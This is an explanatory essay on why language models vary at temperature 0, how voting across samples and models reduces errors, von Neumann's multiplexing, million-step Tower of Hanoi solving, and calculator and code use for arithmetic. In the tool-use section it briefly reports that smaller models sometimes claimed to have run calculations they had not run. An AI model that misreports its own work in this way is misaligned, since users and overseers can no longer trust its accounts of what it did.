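If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at 0, and by convention temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token. That should give the same answer every time. However, according to Real Python, Anthropic's interface accepts only a temperature of 1 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

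### Why temperature 0 still gives varying answers

Language models hosted on company servers often give different answers to the same question at temperature 0. The underlying reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, so adding 0.4 three times, one at a time, leaves 100. But if the last two 0.4s are added together first, the sum becomes 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

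Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the calculation of the scores typically contains no step that depends on which core finishes first, and that a graphics processor repeating the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result each time. This rules out a popular explanation for the changing order, that a chip's cores finish at unpredictable times and add their results as they arrive.

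The main cause is the batch size, which is the number of users' requests that the server processes together. It affects how the software divides up the sums. With one request, the software may split four numbers between two cores and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, it may give each core a whole request and add *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in order. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but each user controls only their own.

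These rounding differences usually change nothing, but can matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%. A tiny error can reverse their order and so change the next word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the problem is especially pronounced in models that write out long chains of reasoning, because an early difference can change everything after it.

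Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. After the researchers rewrote the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

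*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to restore identical output. The system reads each user's prompt on its own, then generates all the answers in batches of one fixed size, filling any empty places with dummy requests. It also gives each request its own stream of random numbers, which makes even answers drawn at a temperature above 0 repeatable. In a test at temperature 0.6, each of three large models gave the same tokens, with identical probabilities, for all 32 prompts whether it processed them alone or together. The test covered only the first eight tokens of each answer, but the researchers also prove that the method works at any length on a fixed hardware and software set-up. The system generated 15% to 324% more text per second than software of the kind Thinking Machines Lab used. It wastes computation when there are few requests, because dummy requests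 then fill most of each batch.

CoRun fixes only part of the execution, so requests can still arrive in any order and take any place in the batch. *Vosti* (2026) generalises this into a requirement that a server's scheduling and storage choices should affect speed but not results.

### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Removing the randomness does not correct a model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token, and the correct token has a probability of 40%. At temperature 1 the model is right on 40% of runs, but at temperature 0 it is always wrong. If the correct token has a probability of 60%, temperature 0 makes the model always right. For one-token answers, a vote over very many runs at temperature 1 settles on the same answer as temperature 0, so it is no more accurate.

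Longer answers can behave differently, because temperature 0 picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to a wrong answer, while the other two, at 35% and 25%, always lead to the right one. At temperature 0 the model always picks the first and is always wrong. At temperature 1 it is right 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many samples would almost certainly be right.

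Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how much supposedly deterministic models vary. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs of the same model on the same task. They also compared a best possible score, which counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, with a worst possible score, which counts it only if all ten did. The gap between these scores was up to 70%, but no single run scored at either extreme.

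These two scores also show how many of a model's errors were systematic. An earlier version of the study, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gives them for each task. For 100 college mathematics questions with four options each, they imply the following:

| Model | Right in all ten runs | Right in some runs | Wrong in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
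|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 5 | 61 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 44 | 12 | 50 |
| Llama-3-70B | 22 | 63 | 15 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 46 | 50 | 22 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3 | 72 | 25 | 7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the most repeatable of the five models, but it got 61 questions wrong every time. Making it perfectly repeatable could have affected its score on only five questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on only half of the questions, yet its median score was 69, compared with 38 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models are old, and some of the variation may come from the hard-coded rules used to extract the answers.

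### The case for keeping the variation

Joshi and colleagues argue that making a model always give one answer hides useful information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a single fixed output does not show whether its probability was 99% or 40%. They also argue that repeated sampling finds rare but dangerous outputs that a deterministic test would miss, so the test can make a model look safer than it is.

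The table above suggests that disagreement between runs is a useful sign of possible error for GPT-4o but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the 50 questions where GPT-4o always gave the same answer, it was right on 44, or 88%. On the other 50, it was right only about half the time in a typical run. A user who trusted the consistent answers and checked the rest would have caught most of its errors. The same rule would not have helped with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was right on 38% of the questions where its answers agreed and about 36% of the others.

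Sampling can be repeatable, so those who want determinism and those who want variation disagree less than it seems. With a system like CoRun, a user can ask a question ten times with ten different seeds, see how much the answers vary, and later reproduce all ten exactly. This removes the accidental variation, which depends on other people's requests, and keeps the deliberate variation. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish the two, and mainly want the frequencies of the different answers to stay stable.

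Variation between a model's runs also need not affect the larger task. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points out that a controlled business process doesn't require every run of the model to repeat exactly, and that what matters is whether the variation reaches the states the process treats as authoritative.

### Is a language model a Monte Carlo algorithm?

A Monte Carlo algorithm has a bounded probability of error, and reliable voting needs a bound for every input, like the one Rabin proved for the Miller–Rabin test. A language model that draws its tokens with fresh random numbers meets only part of the definition. Its errors on a fixed question are independent from run to run, but their probability has no proven bound and could be 1% or 100%. Benchmark scores don't provide this bound because they are averages, and procedures as different as A, B and C earlier can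 all score 90%.

Voting therefore helps a language model only on questions where its errors vary between runs and the right answer is the most likely one. On those questions it works as it does for a Monte Carlo algorithm, but researchers have to find out by experiment how common such questions are.

### A committee of 28 models

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, ran a large experiment of this kind. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject items in four tasks:

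| Task | Items | What made an item bad |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim against evidence | 400 | The evidence refuted the claim |
| Checking a solution to a school mathematics problem | 400 | One planted arithmetic error |
| Reviewing a short program | 357 | A small change that made it fail a test |
| Judging an answer to a question | 400 | The answer was a common misconception |

Twenty of the models had downloadable weights, and the other eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ran on companies' servers. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, which gave 174,384 votes.

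To measure how strongly voters' errors are correlated, Li and Hai treat each vote as determined by a hidden score. Part of the score is common to all voters and reflects things such as how misleading the item is. The rest is specific to each voter. The vote is right if the total is below a cut-off. The *latent error correlation*, ρ, is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part. At ρ = 0 the voters err independently, and at ρ = 1 equally accurate voters are always right or wrong together. If two voters are each wrong on 20% of items, independent errors would make both wrong on 4%, but at ρ = 0.58 both are wrong on about 10%.

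When the two voters were samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority of three samples reduced the average loss, which combines the share of good items rejected with the share of bad items accepted, by only 0.001. Separate runs on one question are still independent, but across many questions the runs go wrong together because the same questions mislead the model each time.

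Different models did better, but their errors still overlapped. For pairs of downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Choosing models from different developers may not be enough to make their errors more varied, because Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs after adjusting for the models' ability and the task.

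They also derive a formula for the error that remains with an unlimited number of voters. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below *x*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. A voter who is right with probability *p* has a cut-off of Φ⁻¹(*p*). With enough voters, the individual parts of their scores balance out, so the majority is right exactly when the common part is below the cut-off. The common part has a standard deviation of √ρ, so the majority is wrong with probability

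Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ).

For *p* = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.842. With ρ = 0.58, √ρ is 0.762, and 0.842 divided by 0.762 is 1.105. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.105 about 13% of the time, so an unlimited committee reduces the error only from 20% to about 13%. With independent errors, the committee's error would fall to zero. Most pairs of different models had correlations between 0.24 and 0.85, which would leave an error between 4% and 18%.

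Unanimous agreement can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Li and Hai show that if voters' errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, approval by all nine committee members can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate a similar effect for nine simulated voters. Each voter normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and each errs 90% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 11.75% of all cases and in 24% of unanimous votes. Without shared failures, the majority would be wrong in only 1.96% of cases.

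Li and Hai found that changing the number of approvals needed to accept an item helped more than allowing for correlation. For example, if accepting a bad program is much worse than rejecting a good one, a committee of seven might require six approvals instead of four. Setting the number based on the voters' error rates and how serious each mistake is reduced the average loss from 0.60 under majority voting to 0.53. Also allowing for correlation reduced it to 0.51, and nearly all of this gain came from committees of different models.

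The study has several limitations. The models gave one-word verdicts with their reasoning switched off, the setting in which voting helps least. Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for models that approved or rejected almost everything, which was common in the mathematics and code tasks. The estimates often needed numerical adjustment, and the figure of 1.00 partly reflects the method's upper limit. The formula also assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that a single common factor explains their shared errors, so it describes an idealised committee.

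### Where voting helped

Voting has more to work with when models reason at length. The best-known method is *self-consistency*, which samples several step-by-step solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. Like any vote among many possible answers, it can succeed even when fewer than half of the solutions are right. Joshi and colleagues report that its accuracy falls sharply when the model must generate deterministically, as one would expect, since ten identical solutions are worth no more than one. (One can also vote on each step of a long task instead of on the final answer.)

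In Li and Hai's own data, reasoning made errors less uniform. When five models checked 200 claims step by step, with three samples per model, the correlation between samples from the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.60 to 0.98. Among eleven downloadable models, reasoning also reduced the estimated correlation between different models in all four tasks, although in mathematics the drop could have been due to chance. For the eight models on companies' servers, the data were too sparse to show a clear change.

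Larger mixed committees did better too, even with one-word answers. Increasing the number of models from three to 25 reduced the average loss from 0.245 to 0.194 for checking claims, from 0.527 to 0.458 for reviewing code, and from 0.522 to 0.467 for judging truthfulness. For mathematics, the loss rose slightly, from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the smaller models were close to guessing on that task, which is probably why adding more of them did not help.

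## Correcting errors step by step in a long computation

In a long calculation, each answer becomes part of the next question. Let the per-step error rate be *e*, the probability that one step goes wrong when all earlier steps were right. If any wrong step spoils the result, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

At an error rate of 1% per step, a model that would score 99% on a test of separate questions completes a 1,000-step procedure correctly with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. An error rate of 0.1% raises the chance to 37%, and 0.01% raises it to 90%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows a procedure ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

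The formula assumes that no later step repairs a mistake and that every step matters. It does not require errors to be independent, because *e* is the chance that a step goes wrong when all the earlier steps were right. In trial division, not every step matters, since most of the divisions could go wrong without changing the verdict. A chain in which each step works on the previous result usually meets both assumptions. Zhao and colleagues tested such a chain on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each step multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. The model got about 4.9% of single steps wrong, so the formula predicts that 45% of 16-step chains will succeed. In the test, 51 out of 100 did.

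### Voting on whole runs or on single steps

Suppose a procedure has 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and ends in a yes or a no. If runs with any error give either answer equally often, each run has a 50.002% chance of being right. This is better than chance, so a majority vote over enough runs would work, but Hoeffding's bound guarantees an error probability below 1% only after about 5 billion runs.

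When the output is a long list of moves, wrong runs seldom agree with one another, so the correct list may be the most common one even if few runs produce it. But collecting three correct runs takes about 70,000 attempts, or 70 million steps, while collecting three correct answers to each step separately takes about 3,030 steps. The difference arises because a mistake at one step spoils a whole run, but only one vote if the voting is done step by step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps that each vote covers.

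### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine or a nervous system could work reliably with unreliable parts. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, printed 1956), he studied networks of simple parts that each turn a few yes-or-no signals into one. Each part independently gives the wrong output with probability *ε*.

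If a part repeatedly copies a single signal, the chance that the signal is still right after *s* copies is 1/2 + (1 − 2*ε*)^*s*/2. With *ε* = 0.5% and 1,000 copies, this is 50.002%, the same as for the yes-or-no procedure above. Von Neumann thought the main danger was an irrelevant output, one that no longer depended on the input, rather than a wrong one.

His remedy was to run three copies of a network and feed their outputs into a part that reports the majority. If each input to this part is wrong with probability *η*, independently, its output is wrong with probability

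*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

With *ε* = 1%, a 10% error rate in the inputs falls to 3.7%. Repeating the process lowers it to 1.4%, then 1.1%, and it settles at about 1.03%. With *ε* = 20%, the same 10% rate rises to 22%, then 27%, and approaches 50%.

The boundary between the two cases is *ε* = 1/6. If the inputs are only slightly better than chance, with an error of 1/2 − *d* for some small *d*, a perfect majority part would increase the margin from *d* to about 1.5*d*. The part's faults multiply this margin by 1 − 2*ε*, so it grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2*ε*) is more than 1, which requires *ε* to be less than 1/6.

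Tripling the network at every stage roughly triples the number of parts for each extra step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 copies of each part, which von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe. His proof of this method applies only to parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. The method also cannot make the output more reliable than the single part that produces it.

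He solved both problems with a method he called *multiplexing*:

1. Carry each signal on a bundle of *N* wires instead of one. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are on, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.
2. Replace each part with *N* copies, each of which takes one wire from every incoming bundle.
3. Shuffle the wires of the resulting bundle and pass them through a restoring stage, which pushes the share of wires that are on back towards 0% or 100%.

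Without the restoring stage, errors would build up, because a wrong wire in either incoming bundle can make an outgoing wire wrong. Parts that each take the majority of three randomly chosen wires can do the restoring. If 80% of the wires are on, each part's output is on with probability 3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³, or about 90%. A second round raises this to 97%. The shuffling keeps the errors on the three wires independent. If the same wires were always grouped together, errors could persist.

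For his detailed calculation, von Neumann used parts that output no only when both inputs are yes. With these parts, the method works only if each one fails less than 1.07% of the time. Each original part becomes 3*N* parts, *N* to do the work and 2*N* to restore the signal. He calculated that with *ε* = 0.5%, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles a quarter larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He judged the method impractical with the components of his day, though not necessarily for the brain.

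The number of copies grows slowly with the size of the task. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) gives the result in its modern form, that a circuit of *N* parts has a reliable version with *N* log *N* parts, up to a constant factor. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, report that von Neumann argued for this logarithmic growth and that Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous. They also list improved limits on *ε* for circuits in which each part's output goes to only one other part. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller showed that three-input majority parts can support computation up to *ε* = 1/6 if the parts that do the computing are chosen well. With von Neumann's two-input parts alone, the limit is about 8.9%.

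These results assume that parts fail independently and at a known rate. Von Neumann called a constant failure rate unrealistic, since a part may fail more often on some inputs than on others. The same problem arises when the parts are calls to a language model. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, an early version of the idea for learned agents, which would combine several copies of an agent that seldom fails into one that fails even less often.

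### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

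Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that treats every move as a separate task. Each call to the model receives the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions, which go into the prompt for the following move. No other text passes from one move to the next.

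For each move, MAKER keeps sampling replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies give the same answer, which is the hardest case for the vote. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

To derive this, we can swap the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, which gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins.

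The table applies the formula to *p* = 0.99 and the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead, *k* | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising *k* from 3 to 4 takes a third more computation and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the system can handle a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the size of von Neumann's bundles.

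Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Their formula predicted that it would be the cheapest of the proprietary models they considered. The downloadable model gpt-oss-20B had a lower predicted cost, but the service that ran it was less reliable. gpt-4.1-mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, which is better than the table assumes. At that rate, a lead of two would give a 35% chance of a perfect solution and a lead of three a 99.9% chance, and they used *k* = 3. They also tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. No move went wrong both times, which suggests that most of the errors did not come from a fixed set of difficult moves.

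MAKER also discards suspicious replies instead of trying to repair them. It rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by leaving a disk out of the new positions. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because errors clustered on the same moves. If errors had been spread evenly, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Without the filter, both were wrong much more often.

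The full run solved the puzzle without a wrong move. Nearly all moves needed only a few votes, but move 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to shift disk 2 from the top of one peg to another. The sampled wrong replies mistook disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the peg. They differed in where they put disk 13 in the list of positions, which split the wrong votes between two answers. Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples after the vote had ended and found that the right answer's lead kept growing. They could not explain why this move was so much harder than the others.

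The strategy in the prompt left the model with little to work out, and a short program could do the same task. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. They also tried a version in which the model breaks the problem into parts itself, with voting at each stage. With a large enough *k*, this version correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in a test and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

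### When a few steps cause most of the errors

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the same voting rule to a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, but without MAKER's filter for suspicious replies. A row of cells holds *n* red checkers on the left and *n* blue ones on the right, with one empty cell between them, and the two colours must change places. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for *n* = 13. As with MAKER, the prompt included a strategy, and they called the model separately for each move.

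The table gives the share of 50 attempts that OpenAI's o4-mini completed without error. The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's method, which adds a short look-ahead.

| Size, *n* | Moves | Voting on each move, *k* = 3 | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

These puzzles are thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, so length cannot explain the failures. When Pushkin and Abbé sampled each move 50 times, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern at size 15.

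One such move is enough to make the vote fail. Suppose 194 moves are always right and the other is right 40% of the time, and its wrong replies all agree. With *k* = 3, the right answer wins the vote on that move only 23% of the time. Raising *k* to 10 reduces this to 1.7%, because a larger *k* makes the more common answer more likely to win, and here that answer is wrong. The average error rate over all 195 moves is only 0.3%. If every move had that error rate, voting with *k* = 3 would fail on about six puzzles in a million.

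Most of o4-mini's errors in Checkers Jumping came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. On its hardest moves, a checker joined a long row of checkers of the same colour, and the model usually left one out when writing the row. Language models are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes a position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested this.

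Their method, LEAD, first samples *n* replies for the next move and accepts the answer if all of them agree. If they disagree, it switches to look-ahead:

1. Ask the model for the next eight moves from the current position.
2. Ask it for eight moves from the previous position as well, and resample until the first of them matches the move already made.
3. Take the move in question from each reply and count it as a vote.
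4. Repeat until one answer is three votes ahead.

Look-ahead helps because a move that is hard at the start of a reply may be easy in the middle of one. GPT-5.2's hardest move at size 15 was number 63, which it got right 50% of the time when its reply began there, 74% when it began one move earlier and every time when it began two moves earlier. The replies that began one move earlier also got their first move right 74% of the time, which suggests that once the first move was right, the hard one nearly always was too. Step 2 uses this by keeping only replies that start correctly. Pushkin and Abbé also think a wrong move can lead to a contradiction later in the same reply, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

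Of the parts of the method removed in tests, votes from more than one starting position mattered most. With votes from the current position only, o4-mini's success at size 13 fell from 76% to 0%. It fell to 28% without the additional moves beyond the one in question, and to 52% without the consistency check.

Look-ahead uses many more tokens than voting alone: about 7 million per attempt for o4-mini at size 13, compared with 1.5 million. The method can also fail at the first stage, since it accepts a wrong answer if all the initial replies agree on it. If nine replies in ten give the same wrong answer, 17 replies will be unanimously wrong about 17% of the time, but 70 replies only about 0.06% of the time. For GPT-5.2 at size 17, Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of initial replies to 70, and the method then solved 80% of puzzles.

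They also doubt that MAKER's filter would catch consistent errors like these, because a model can be confident and wrong. A filter may help with this puzzle, though, because a board with a missing checker is too short. MAKER's filter for the Tower of Hanoi already rejects any position that does not list every disk exactly once, and a similar rule could reject most of o4-mini's wrong boards before the vote. It would not catch wrong answers that have the right number of checkers.

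Different models found different moves hard, so a committee of different models might also help. Zhao and colleagues found that the error rate of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also varied sharply between the steps of their arithmetic chains.

### How many samples voting needs

Even when the right answer is always the most likely one, there is a limit to how cheaply voting can work. Zhao and colleagues prove that without feedback on whether a step is correct, a reliable procedure can need on the order of

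*n* · log(*n*/*δ*) / *γ*²

calls to the model. Here *n* is the number of steps, *δ* is the acceptable probability that the whole procedure fails, and *γ* is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one.

The proof constructs a task, a path through *n* forks with one correct turn at each. Every sample at a fork gives the correct turn with probability (1 + *γ*)/2. After a wrong turn, the later forks look the same as those on the correct path, so the procedure cannot detect the mistake, and it cannot go back. The factor 1/*γ*² appears because, as in any majority vote, the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of the margin when the margin is small. The logarithm appears because the chance of error at each step has to be about *δ*/*n*, and each extra sample reduces that chance by only a constant factor.

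For 1,000 steps, a gap of 0.2 and a 1% chance of failure, the exact bound is at least 59,000 calls on average, or 59 per step. A gap of 0.02 requires a hundred times as many. Simple voting comes within a constant factor of the bound when each step has only a few possible wrong answers, so no other way of combining the samples could do much better on this task. If the gap is zero or negative at even one step, as on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, no number of samples is enough. LEAD can still succeed there because it also samples from earlier positions, which the theorem does not allow. In the constructed task, earlier forks would give no information about the current one.

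A perfect checker at each step removes the logarithmic factor from the number of attempts. If there are two possible answers and the probability of the right one is 0.2 higher, each attempt is right 60% of the time, so 1,000 steps take about 1,670 attempts on average, plus a check of each attempt.

Visible failures are also easier to recover from. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, use the theory of error-correcting codes to predict when a network of agents can fill in the parts of a task that some of them failed to complete. They assume that agents may decline to answer and that messages between them may be lost, but that any answer that arrives is right. The theory does not cover confident wrong answers or errors that several agents share.

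Zhao and colleagues compared the approaches on 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem used the answer to an earlier one. When GPT-6 Astra solved a whole chain in one call, it got 65 of the 70 final answers right. When it solved one problem per call, with the full history in each prompt, it got 67 right. When each call received only the results it needed, and another call accepted or rejected each answer, all 70 chains were right at every step. The differences are small because there were so few failures, and either the shorter prompts or the checking could explain the last arrangement's lead over the full-history version.

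## Giving exact subtasks to a program or a proof checker

Voting and look-ahead leave every exact step to the language model. The model can instead write or call an ordinary program to do the step, or propose an answer that a deterministic checker accepts or rejects.

### Calculating with and without code

A model with *code execution* writes a short program as part of its reply. The software around the model runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

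In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of the same length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Six models without tools became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a few lines of Python, stayed close to 100%. Without code, 92.4% of the same model's errors came from misaligning the numbers or from carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10. In 27 + 32, for example, the last column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 6 as the first digit instead of 5. In some models, these carrying errors were roughly independent from column to column, so each such column reduced the chance of a correct sum, as each step does in a long procedure.

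Newer models do much better without tools, especially when they reason at length. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning, but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems, made up of sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. These three models' errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and in the same form as its right ones, so a user would have had no warning.

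Code makes less difference when the arithmetic is short. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere to solve, once by writing a Python function and once by reasoning directly. For models that could program, the two scores differed by about three percentage points or less.

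Code helped most with long or repetitive calculations. On three hard problems, direct answers exceeded the length limit, whereas even the longest problem, with 11 parts, took fewer than 40 lines of Python. In another problem, the formula for a particle's diameter included a correction that depended on the diameter itself. The usual method is to guess a value, substitute it, and repeat with each new result until it stops changing. Direct answers often stopped after one substitution, but a program could continue until the value settled.

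*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares written reasoning with programs in Python and in Lean, a language that can also express proofs. The advantage of running a Lean program over written reasoning grew with the number of operations in the problem, and Python did about as well as Lean. On some other sets of arithmetic problems, the advantage shrank or reversed.

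### What stays random

The program's run is deterministic, but the model still decides whether to call it, what to put into it and what to do with the result. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how well four small models decided whether to call a calculator. Each model first tried each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without one. If a model got a problem wrong even once, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. They then offered the model the calculator to see whether it would call it.

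| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Needed it, but the model did not call it | Did not need it, but the model called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 140 | 1,526 |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 581 | 481 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 1,204 | 335 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 1,559 | 600 |

Llama-3.2-3B failed to use the calculator on three-quarters of the problems where it needed one. Cheng and colleagues could often predict from a model's internal activations that it needed the tool, and most of the mismatches between needing the tool and using it arose because the model did not act on this signal. The surrounding software can remove this source of error by requiring the call.

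An unnecessary call usually only wastes time. In the multiplication tests of *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer for four of the models and almost never made a right one wrong. But a Llama 3.2 model changed 166 right answers to wrong ones when it had the calculator. When Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution made a mistake in Bie and colleagues' test, it had either not used the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. Ran and colleagues found that smaller models occasionally claimed to have run a calculation they had not run.

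The program may also be wrong. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, 72.6% of the programs from the smallest Qwen3 model ran successfully, compared with 99.6% from a model about 13 times as large. A crash is visible, but a program that uses the wrong formula returns the same wrong number on every run. The strongest models that Ran and colleagues tested made most of their remaining errors this way. They tended to fall back on a standard method even when the problem's conditions ruled it out.

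Mohsenvand proves a general error bound for a chain of exact calls. The final answer can be wrong only if a call computes the wrong function, an input is wrong, or the rule for combining the results is wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these three failures, whether or not they are independent.

### A language model that does exact arithmetic

Mohsenvand also trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do arithmetic exactly without calling a calculator. It works on a grid of digits, as a pupil does on squared paper. At each step the model receives three cells and returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary software writes these on the grid and moves to the next three cells. The model can access its earlier steps only through the grid.

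This leaves few cases to test. In a column addition, each number contributes one of ten digits or a blank, and the incoming carry is 0 or 1, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views. All the procedures together, including long multiplication and division, need 2,446. If the model is right on each of these, it is right on every calculation of any length, because each step depends only on its view. Mohsenvand ran all 2,446 on a laptop in three and a half minutes, and the model got every one right. It then solved every problem in a set of 220 on which GPT-6.1 Sol made three mistakes. Before the training, the same small model had solved 23 of them.

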